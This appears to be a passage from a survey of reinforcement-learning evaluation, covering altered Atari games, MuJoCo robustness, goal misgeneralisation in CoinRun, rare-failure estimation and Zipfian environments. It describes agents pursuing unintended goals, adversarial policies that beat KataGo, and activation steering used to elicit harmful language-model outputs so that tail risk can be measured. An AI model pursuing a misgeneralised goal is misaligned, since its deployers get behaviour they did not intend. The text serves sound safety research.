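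Delfosse's group had found earlier that Pong agents rely on the position of the opponent's paddle. To test this, they kept the opponent still while the ball travelled towards the agent, by overwriting the paddle's position with its previous value. The ball behaved as usual, so a player who watches the ball should find the game no harder. PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. IMPALA's score hardly changed, so agents don't always depend on this cue.

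Importance maps, a common way to look inside such an agent, highlight the parts of the image that most affect its choice. In *Pong*, they highlight the ball and both paddles, but they don't show what the agent uses each object for.

PPO can learn the changed game, so difficulty does not explain its low score. In shorter experiments by Delfosse and colleagues (2024), a PPO agent trained on the changed version of *Pong* from the start scored 18.1 on it. PPO trained on ordinary *Pong* scored 16.0 on that game but −12.6 on the changed version.

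The same check gives a different result for *Kangaroo*. PPO agents trained on the version without monkeys and coconuts also scored zero. In the ordinary game, an agent can collect points by punching monkeys. Without monkeys, it has to climb a long way before it scores, and it may never discover that climbing earns points. The zeros still show that agents hadn't learned to reach the top of the level, but they aren't evidence of a misleading visual cue.

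Some of the failures come from how agents process the image, but others remain when the image is simplified. Delfosse and colleagues also tested PPO agents that receive a simplified image showing only where the objects are. With one such format, turning the boxer red left the agent's score unchanged at 96. But changes to other games still cut scores from 8,425 to 0 in *Kangaroo* and from 4,227 to 548 in *Ms Pac-Man*.

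### Is the comparison with people fair?

The human players had an advantage because they could learn during their 15 minutes on the changed game, while the agents could not. The players also all played the original first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. A second group that played the original twice would have shown how much practice alone improved scores.

Only about eight people played each game, and their scores varied widely. In *Pong*, the 95 percent interval for their average score ran from −18 to −10 on the original and from −17 to −6 on the changed version, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. This uncertainty matters less in *Seaquest* and *River Raid*, where scores rose more than fourfold, and for the study's main purpose of checking that the changes didn't make the games much harder for people.

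People scored about 37 percent lower in the new *Ms Pac-Man* maze, adjusted for random play, while IMPALA scored 87 percent lower. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the human players may have been tired, or may have learned safe routes that didn't exist in the new maze. If they had learned such routes, people also overfit to a single maze, though less severely than IMPALA.

The study also ran only 30 episodes per version, which is too few to measure moderate changes in score. IMPALA's average score in *Space Invaders* fell from 11,514 to 8,252, a drop well within the uncertainty of the two averages.

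### Changing the conditions in MuJoCo

MuJoCo agents receive numbers instead of pictures, so they can't depend on an object's colour, though they can still depend on exact physics. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the usual tasks and then tested them under four kinds of disturbance. Three added noise to the agent's observations, to its actions, or to the physics at each step. The fourth changed conditions such as body mass, wind, friction and gravity at the start of an episode and kept them fixed until the end.

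For PPO on Walker2d, the average returns over 12 training seeds were:

| Disturbance in testing | None | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 3,724 | 2,522 | 938 |
| Noisy actions | 3,679 | 2,096 | 920 |
| Physics varies at every step | 3,756 | 3,134 | 2,529 |
| Physics differs between episodes | 3,725 | 3,229 | 2,462 |

The agents coped better with changes in the physics than with errors in their own observations and movements. Returns fell by only about a third, even under the stronger physics changes, a much milder failure than those in *Boxing* or *Kangaroo*. A memorised route can be useless in a new maze, whereas a heavier body only slightly changes how an agent has to walk.

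Training with noise helped in some cases. Agents trained with action noise of 0.2 scored 3,044 at that noise level, compared with 2,096 for ordinary agents. At twice that level, they scored 1,952, compared with 920 for ordinary agents. Training under varied physics didn't clearly help Walker2d agents handle new physics, though across all five tasks it often made agents more robust.

Zhao and colleagues then asked whether the agent with the best training score is also the most robust. They compared seven variants of PPO, measuring robustness by the area under the curve of return against disturbance strength. Training score and robustness were negatively correlated in 18 of the 20 combinations of five tasks and four disturbances. The correlation reached −0.95 for HalfCheetah with noisy observations. They concluded that choosing methods by training score will often favour the least robust one.

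This conclusion is stronger than the data allow. With only seven variants, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.75 to be statistically significant, and only three of the 20 correlations are. The 20 results also aren't independent, because they all use the same variants. A safer conclusion is that a high training score did not guarantee robustness, and in a few cases was clearly associated with less of it.

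### Do two versions of Hopper agree?

A learning method's score on one benchmark task should also indicate how well the method will do when it trains on similar tasks. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) checked this in *Can we hop in general?* with two widely used versions of the one-legged Hopper, from Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both use the MuJoCo engine and require the robot to hop forward.

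The differences look minor. The DeepMind robot has one more joint in its torso, and its reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. An episode doesn't end when the robot falls, so it stays on the ground and gets no reward.

The researchers used 30 seeds to compare SAC, which learns directly from experience, with MBPO and ALM, which also learn a model of the environment. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM did at least as well as SAC. On the DeepMind version, SAC learned something but struggled, while MBPO and ALM earned no reward. Researchers who used only the Gym version would have concluded that learning a model helps, the opposite of what they would have concluded from the DeepMind version alone.

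To test the most obvious explanation for the difference, Voelcker and colleagues removed the Gym version's rule that ends an episode when the agent falls. MBPO then struggled, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before, so the rule explains only part of the difference.

The change mattered more for a fourth method, DIAYN, which gets no reward from the task and instead tries to learn a set of clearly different behaviours. "Diversity Is All You Need", the paper that introduced it, reported a variety of hopping movements on the Gym version. On the DeepMind version, the robot went straight into various poses and stayed still. If falling over doesn't end the episode, the robot can easily meet DIAYN's goal by lying on the ground in 20 different positions.

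This is a case study of one robot, and the papers introducing the four methods all reported results on the Gym version, so the methods' settings may suit that version. Another method that learns a model, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind Hopper. This strengthens the practical conclusion that a ranking of methods on one version of Hopper doesn't reliably predict their ranking on another.

### Competent play towards the wrong goal

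An agent's score can fall in a changed task because the agent can no longer act competently, like a robot that falls over when the floor is slippery. The score can also fall because the agent still acts competently but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this second failure goal misgeneralisation.

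Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin is normally always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. They trained an agent this way and then put the coin in random places. The agent jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies as skilfully as before, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The agent might have learned to reach the wall at the end, where the coin had always been, so they ran a further test in which it could pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so it had apparently learned to go right rather than to reach the wall.

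The agent's estimate of future reward was wrong in a different way. It was highest beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs of the same problem in a CoinRun agent that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This help improved the agent's results, but with methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all.

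A score gives little idea of whether an agent can handle small changes to the task. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.5 percent. A player moving through a level often touches the coin by accident, so the standard agent's score is weak evidence that it had even partly learned the task. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

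Langosco's team found similar behaviour in other games. In one, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the numbers, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. In another game, an agent learned to go to a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time.

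It is debatable whether these agents are making a mistake, because nothing in their training showed that the coin mattered and the right-hand side didn't, or that the target's shape mattered more than its colour. Either way, whoever deploys the agent gets behaviour they didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, and say that such failures are unavoidable unless the learning method happens to favour the goal the designers intended. They also argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

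The two failures can be separated formally by comparing how likely the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how likely it would be if the agent were following a fixed set of reactions with no goal. If the path is more likely under the first explanation and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability above 99.9 percent that an agent walking to the old position of a moved target was pursuing a goal, and 7 percent for an agent that had got stuck. The calculation requires a list of all the goals the agent might have, so it isn't practical in a large game.

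Randomly placing the coin in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much better at going to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

Testing on new levels alone would not have exposed the problem. The best CoinRun agents trained by Cobbe's team completed 98 percent of levels they had never seen, but the coin was at the right-hand end of those levels too. A held-out variation can reveal a false cue only if it separates the cue from the real goal, so testers need some idea of which features always occurred together in training.

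### Why an unfamiliar task is a partially observable one

Poor generalisation is closely related to partial observability. An agent in a new task may see everything on the screen and still not know what the task requires. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that this missing knowledge has the same effect as a hidden part of the state.

One example is a guessing game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and tries again with the same picture until it guesses right, which ends the episode. Suppose it has at most 20 guesses, and a new picture looks 70 percent likely to be a shirt and 30 percent likely to be a coat.

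| Strategy | Return if it is a shirt | Return if it is a coat | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep saying "shirt" | 0 | −20 | −6 |
| Guess at random each time, "shirt" 60% of the time | about −0.7 | about −1.5 | about −0.9 |
| Say "shirt", then "coat" if that was wrong | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |

In training, the agent sees the same pictures so often that it learns all the names. Its first guess is then always right, so every strategy for handling mistakes gets a return of 0, and the agent has no reason to learn a good one. Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on a game of this kind with ten types of clothing. On new pictures, it either got the answer immediately or kept repeating the same wrong answer. Simple variants that guessed at random after a mistake, or worked through the remaining options, had the same training score and did better on new pictures.

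The game is fully observable in the usual sense, because the picture determines the answer. But the agent doesn't know the rule that connects the picture to the answer, and its wrong guesses contain information about that rule. An agent without memory can't use this information, so the best it can do is guess at random with suitable probabilities, as in the second row.

Ghosh and colleagues express this with what they call an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means that it concerns knowledge). Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the agent could have learned in training. Usually, many different MDPs are consistent with $\mathcal{D}$. At the start of each episode, we draw one of these, $\mathcal{M}$, according to how probable it is given $\mathcal{D}$. The full state is then the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s)$, but the agent observes only $s$. If $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$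 in $\mathcal{M}$, its value in the epistemic POMDP is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

This is also the return we should expect from the policy in testing, if the probabilities are right. So the policy that best solves this partially observable problem also generalises best. It generally needs memory, even if every task it could meet is fully observable.

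When an agent doesn't know which of several tasks it faces, the best policy may also take actions that would be wrong in each task if the agent knew which it was in. Ghosh's team illustrate this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 percent of the time. In the zoos where it trained, it has learned to read the maps perfectly, so looking through windows only lowers its score, and ordinary training teaches it to rely on the map. But if it can read only 80 percent of maps in new zoos, it should look through the windows there.

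The same reasoning applies to the moved coin. Ordinary CoinRun training leaves open whether the reward is for touching the coin or for reaching the end of the level. An agent that allowed for both would touch the coin on its way to the end, which would take little extra time. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained behaved as if the reward could only be for reaching the end.

The argument requires sensible probabilities for tasks the agent hasn't seen, and nobody knows how to calculate these for a complicated game. As a rough substitute, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on different random selections of the training levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them so that the agent could still choose an action if any of the four favoured it. With 200 training levels, the combined policy did better than PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and about equally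 well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, PPO got worse on new mazes as training went on, and ended up doing worse than the random policy it had started from. The combined policy avoided this decline.

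## How can rare failures be found without millions of test runs?

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure to be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than once in 10,000. Measuring such a rate to within 10 percent takes about a million episodes. Three methods need fewer. Researchers can make dangerous conditions more common in testing and correct for this afterwards, search for failures deliberately, or extrapolate from the riskiest situations in a small test. Each method works only if the tester can control the test environment in certain ways.

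### Making a rare condition common

Suppose a self-driving car meets ice in 1 episode in 1,000, crashes in 10 percent of those episodes, and never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000, so an ordinary test of 1,000 episodes would usually contain no crash.

With importance sampling, the tester makes the dangerous condition common and gives each failure a weight to compensate. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write the estimated failure rate as

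$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the conditions in episode $t$, $p$ is their natural probability, $q$ is their probability in the test, and $c_t$ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it didn't.

If the tester puts ice in half the episodes, each crash on ice has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. A test of 1,000 episodes will contain about 50 crashes, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate. The number of crashes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 6.9$, so the relative error is about 14 percent. With 1,000 ordinary episodes, the relative error is 316 percent, and ordinary testing would need about 526,000 episodes to reduce it to 14 percent. The tester can also apply the same weights to returns to estimate a low quantile or CVaR.

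The tester must be able to switch the ice on and must know how often it occurs naturally. If the estimate assumes ice in 1 episode in 1,000 but it really occurs in 1 in 500, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and no amount of testing on ice will reveal the error.

### What if nobody listed the condition?

Now suppose that low sun on a dry road blinds the car's cameras in 1 episode in 5,000, and the car crashes in half of those episodes. This doubles the true crash rate to 2 in 10,000. A tester who knows only about ice still runs 500 episodes without ice, but these contain only 0.05 crashes caused by the sun on average.

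About 95 percent of such tests will therefore miss the problem and give an estimate of 1 crash in 10,000, with the same reassuring error of 14 percent. In the other 5 percent, a crash in low sun has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of a crash on ice, and the estimate rises to about 21 in 10,000. The average over many tests is still correct, but someone who runs only one test can't rely on that.

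If the tester had put ice in every episode, crashes on dry roads could never have occurred, and the estimate would have been wrong however long the test. The test distribution $q$ must therefore give some probability to every condition in which the agent could fail. Researchers usually ensure this by mixing in ordinary episodes. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does so for a Go2 robot. The robot failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so ordinary testing would need about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures. Mixing in ordinary episodes can't reveal failures caused by a condition the simulator lacks, such as sunlight.

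Long episodes can also make the estimate unreliable. If the tester changes the probability of an event, such as a gust of wind, at every step, an episode's weight is the product of the weights for all its steps. These products can differ enormously between episodes, so a few episodes may determine the whole estimate.

### Letting the failures choose the test

The tester doesn't have to list the dangerous conditions in advance if a program can learn them from failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models solving school mathematics problems built from templates with interchangeable names and numbers. The method first chooses all values equally often, then raises the probability of those that appeared in failures after each batch of problems. After several batches, it uses the resulting distribution for importance sampling.

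The method works because the failures cluster. On one template, about 82 percent of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model calls than ordinary sampling, but in another it needed only about four times fewer. It also distinguished between models that looked equally good. Two models with accuracy above 99.9 percent had failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent on the same template.

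But the program can't learn from failures it hasn't seen, so if a batch contains none, the distribution doesn't change. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures for a reliable estimate, so their savings don't apply to the rarest failures.

Another option is to alter the model instead of the problems. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) changed a language model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled answers from this altered version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

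The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often don't have. The comparison also left out questions for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful answer, so it doesn't confirm the method's smallest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that such small numbers could matter because even one-in-a-billion failures will happen often if a billion people run agents continuously.

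### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues found a way to learn about failures that a fully trained agent almost never has. In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo starts in a random standing pose and must not fall over. After training for only 300,000 episodes, a typical agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes.

Earlier versions of the same agent fell far more often. The researchers recorded each starting pose, the stage of training and whether the agent fell, then trained a network on these records to predict falls. The predictor only needs to identify which starting poses are more dangerous than others, even if it gets the finished agent's failure rate wrong.

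To find a failure, the program draws many random starting poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent falls. To estimate the failure rate, it samples poses at random but favours risky ones, then uses importance weights to correct for that bias. If the predictions were perfect, it would do best to favour poses in proportion to the square root of their risk, so it would favour a pose twice as much if the risk were four times as high.

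They tested the method on the humanoid and on a simulated car that had to drive round randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall:

| Task | Aim | Episodes, ordinary testing | Episodes, with predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Driving | estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
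| Humanoid | estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The first two rows show medians over five agents. The last two show the number of episodes needed for a 95 percent chance of estimating the true rate to within a factor of three.

The savings are much smaller for estimating how often an agent fails than for finding a failure, because a search can concentrate on the worst known pose, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. They are still large enough to help someone choose between agents. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed in ordinary testing, even though the test used more episodes than training had. Choosing by the predictor-guided test gave a version more than three times as reliable as choosing by ordinary testing.

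The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the finished one. If the agent acquires a new weakness late in training, the predictor may rate the situations that trigger it as low-risk, and the estimated failure rate will probably be too low. Running ordinary tests alongside the guided ones limits this error and requires at most twice as many episodes as ordinary testing alone.

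The tester must be able to start an episode from any chosen condition and must have the failure records from training. Replaying only the starts that once caused failures is less reliable. Finding a fall this way took a median of 10,000 episodes, and one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all of those starts but still failed from other poses.

### Searching for likely failures

In many systems, the danger comes from a sequence of events and not just from the starting conditions. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning to search for such sequences. The learner plays the part of the environment, choosing disturbances that make the system under test fail. Its reward is

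$$r = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is how far the system was from failing, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the natural probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. The learner uses the miss distance $d$ to judge whether it is getting closer to a failure. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so the learner favours failures that could plausibly happen. Without the logarithms, it might keep finding crashes in which an oncoming car swerves across the road at the last moment, which no driver could avoid.

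Lee's team tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. Their search found near collisions (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Ordinary sampling with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were told to climb or descend at the same rate, a flaw the developers were already working on. Other failures happened only when pilots flew very aggressively or did the opposite of what the system advised.

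The learner only needed to reset the simulator, set the random seed at each step, and read the probability of that step, the miss distance and whether a failure had occurred. It didn't need access to the simulator's internal state, and it could return to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds instead of loading a saved snapshot.

The 18 percent is the share of searches that succeeded, not the risk to an aircraft. In ordinary simulations of about six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000. When a search found nothing, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed something.

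### Traffic that causes crashes at a known rate

A search for failures can also estimate how often they happen, if we know how much more likely the search made each one. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated cars to drive dangerously around a self-driving car. The simulated cars mostly behave like ordinary traffic, based on records of real driving, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. The program then uses importance weights to correct the estimated failure rate for these added manoeuvres.

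Training the traffic to cause crashes was difficult because almost nothing that happens on a road is useful for learning how. The researchers therefore removed the moments with no crash risk from the training data and joined the remaining ones together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, which it had failed to do when trained on all the data.

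On a simulated two-lane highway, the self-driving car crashed in about 3.2 of every 1,000 tests with the trained traffic, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in ordinary traffic. The unweighted crash rate was about 20,000 times too high, but the weighted rate agreed with the ordinary one. Ordinary testing needed 190 million tests, each 400 metres long, to estimate the rate to within about 30 percent, while the new method needed an average of 91,000. At a simulated roundabout, the number of tests needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. The team also tested a real car on a track, where it responded to simulated cars as if they were real.

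Here, being correct on average means agreeing with the simulated traffic. If real drivers do something dangerous that isn't in the driving records, both the ordinary test and the accelerated one will miss it. The environment therefore needs other road users that the tester can control and a realistic model of how often they behave dangerously.

### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In a competitive game, an opponent can be trained to find an agent's failures. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Each opponent could look up how KataGo would respond to any position but couldn't see its weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved, because a beginner would lose every game against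 a strong version and learn little.

The best-known opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, which was playing at a strength well above any human's, yet it lost to amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured them. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99 percent for most of the game and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Training the opponent took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

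KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training, and the opponent won none of 50 games against a newer version. After further training, the opponent won 47 percent of games against that same version, even though KataGo had more time to search ahead. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another opponent that used a different trick to beat a later version in 91 percent of games. An agent may therefore still have many other failures after its developers fix the ones a search finds.

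This kind of test needs a copy of the agent that can be queried many times and a task with a second player. The usual versions of Atari and MuJoCo tasks have only one player.

### Why a found failure doesn't tell us the failure rate

KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang's team knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Its failure rate was therefore presumably tiny against ordinary players, but it was over 97 percent against the trained opponent. Which rate matters depends on whether anyone will look for the weakness. A human expert later learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

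For accidents that nobody causes on purpose, the natural failure rate matters more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, or miss common ones because it tested the wrong cases. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

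There is an exact link between searching for the worst case and measuring the tail, if the search has a limited budget. Godbout and colleagues consider an adversary that can make random events more likely, but can multiply the probability of any whole sequence of events by at most $\eta$. They use an earlier result that the lowest average return such an adversary can force on a fixed policy is

$$\min_{\text{adversary}} \mathbb{E}[\text{return}] = \mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(\text{return})$$

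We can check this with the earlier policy B, which returns 110 in most episodes and -5,000 in one of every 1,000. An adversary with a budget of 100 can raise the probability of disaster from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. The average return is then $0.1 \times (-5{,}000) + 0.9 \times 110 = -401$, which is B's CVaR over the worst 1 percent of episodes. With an unlimited budget, the adversary could cause a disaster in every episode, so the result would depend only on the worst possible return, however unlikely it was.

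This link holds only if the adversary can read and change the probabilities of random events in the simulator. The physics in a standard MuJoCo task is deterministic, so the adversary could change only the odds of each starting pose.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

A company may test a language model on 1,000 questions and then release it to answer billions. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast failures at the larger scale even when the smaller test found none. They used the fact that a model that answers a question safely once may still answer it badly another time. We can measure how likely a bad answer is by sampling many answers to the same question or calculating their probabilities directly.

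Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds. The forecast assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. This follows if the riskiest questions have what statisticians call a Gumbel tail, one of three shapes that the extremes of a distribution can take under fairly general conditions. The researchers calculate $-\ln(-\ln p)$ for each question's failure probability $p$, fit a straight line to the ten highest values, and extend the line.

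Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 questions have a failure probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from -6 to -4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in $n$. The threshold is then $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2 percent, for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 questions, and about 1.7 percent for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. A model that looked safe in the test would therefore fail fairly often on some questions in wide use.

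Jones's team tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. About 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. Those from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the riskiest ten, were too low 72 percent of the time.

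Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and their questions came from the same source. Forecasts are therefore much less certain for billions of questions from real users, who may try another approach when one fails. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also used their estimates to predict the worst risk among new questions, with good results. But they split rewordings of the same 309 questions at random between the test and the forecast, so nearly every "new" question was a variant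 of one they had already tested.

A tester could try the same approach on a robot or a self-driving car, treating each road or starting position as a question. The test scenarios would still have to include the relevant dangers. If low sun occurs in 1 episode in 5,000, a sample of 1,000 scenarios has an 82 percent chance of containing no example of it, in which case the tester would be fitting the line only to other risks.

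The environment would also have to repeat each scenario many times with fresh randomness to measure how often the agent fails in it. A deterministic simulator provides no small failure probabilities to extrapolate from, so the tester would need another measure of danger, such as how close a simulated car came to crashing.

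## Which weaknesses do purpose-built environments expose?

Researchers have built many environments to test for weaknesses that Atari and MuJoCo miss. Most isolate a single problem, which makes a failure easier to explain. RiskyGrid isolates risk, POBAX (from Tao and colleagues) isolates hidden information, HackAtari tests agents on changed games, and Procgen tests them on new levels. Other environments make some situations rare, hide the true score from the agent, penalise unsafe behaviour separately, supply a known best policy, or disturb a familiar task. Nearly all of these environments still report average scores.

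### Worlds where most situations are rare

Simulated tasks usually vary their content evenly, so an agent in a game with 50 objects meets each about equally often. *Zipfian environments for reinforcement learning* (Chan, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) points out that experience outside simulations is far more uneven. In language, a few words like "the" are extremely common and most words are rare. A self-driving car sees lane markings more often than pedestrians, but its behaviour near pedestrians matters more.

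They built three environments in which frequency follows a power law known as Zipf's law. If we rank the situations from the most common to the rarest, the probability of the one at rank $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how uneven they are. If $\alpha$ is 0, all situations are equally common. If it is 1, the second most common situation occurs half as often as the most common, and the third occurs a third as often. With 50 objects and an $\alpha$ of 3, the most common object comes up in 83 percent of draws, while the ten rarest together come up about once in 11,000 draws.

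In the first environment, Zipf's Playroom, the agent stands in a simulated 3D room with three objects drawn from a set of 50. It receives a written instruction to lift one of them, and gets 1 point for lifting the right object and 0 for lifting another. $\alpha$ is 3, but the three objects must differ, so rare ones appear considerably more often than in single draws. In a harder version, with an $\alpha$ of 2, the agent has to put the named object into one of two boxes.

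Zipf's Labyrinth uses 30 existing 3D tasks with an $\alpha$ of 1. The most common task takes up 25 percent of training episodes and the rarest less than 1 percent.

Zipf's Gridworld is a simpler 2D world with 20 fixed maps, each containing 20 objects. The agent sees a picture of a target object and has to walk to it without touching any other. The frequency of each map follows a power law, as does the frequency with which each object on a map is the target. The four rarest maps make up 0.7 percent of episodes. If the targets are equally skewed, the agent has to find one of the four rarest targets on one of these maps about once in 18,000 episodes.

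Chan and colleagues trained agents on the skewed distribution and then scored them in three ways: at the training frequencies, with all situations equally likely, and on only the rarest fifth. In Gridworld, the last test used the rarest fifth of objects on the rarest fifth of maps. The table shows median results over three runs for IMPALA, one of the learning methods they tested. The Labyrinth scores are relative to human players, and the others are success rates.

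| Environment | Training frequencies | All equally likely | Rarest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | at least 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Playroom, putting in a box | at least 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Labyrinth | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Labyrinth, order of tasks reversed | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Gridworld | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Gridworld, agent also learns to reconstruct images | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

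The last row has the largest gap. An agent that succeeded in 99 percent of episodes at the training frequencies failed in 71 percent of the rarest cases. These cases are so rare that solving all of them instead of none would change the agent's training score by only about 0.00005.

Gridworld is also the clearest of the three tests. The agent's starting place and the objects stay fixed within each map, so it could succeed by memorising a route to each target. Its failures therefore come from learning too little about rare cases rather than from meeting anything new. In the box task, however, agents practised using the boxes only with the ten most common objects, so the rare objects also test whether an agent can combine two skills it learned separately.

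The Labyrinth result is less clear, because the tasks differ in difficulty and performance on the rare tasks was no worse than on the average task. But scores weighted by training frequency were higher than the average that weights all tasks equally, in both task orders. If difficulty alone had caused this gap, we would expect it to reverse when the order was reversed.

The usual remedies helped only a little. Learning to reconstruct images raised the Gridworld score by 0.05 on the rarest cases and by 0.11 on all cases. In the box task, replaying surprising experiences more often raised the score of an agent called R2D2 on rare objects from 0.36 to 0.44. In Gridworld, a network without memory scored 0.77 when all cases were equally likely, compared with 0.69 for the standard recurrent network, but on the rarest cases it scored 0.13 compared with 0.24. Such comparisons between agents are only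 suggestive because each agent had only three runs.

Chan and colleagues had expected reinforcement learning to make performance on rare objects worse, because an agent that pursues familiar rewards skews its own experience further. They compared an agent that had to approach a named object with an ordinary image classifier that had to identify whether the object was on the left or right. The agent scored 0.66 on rare objects and the classifier 0.64, so in this task the uneven data seem enough to explain the failure.

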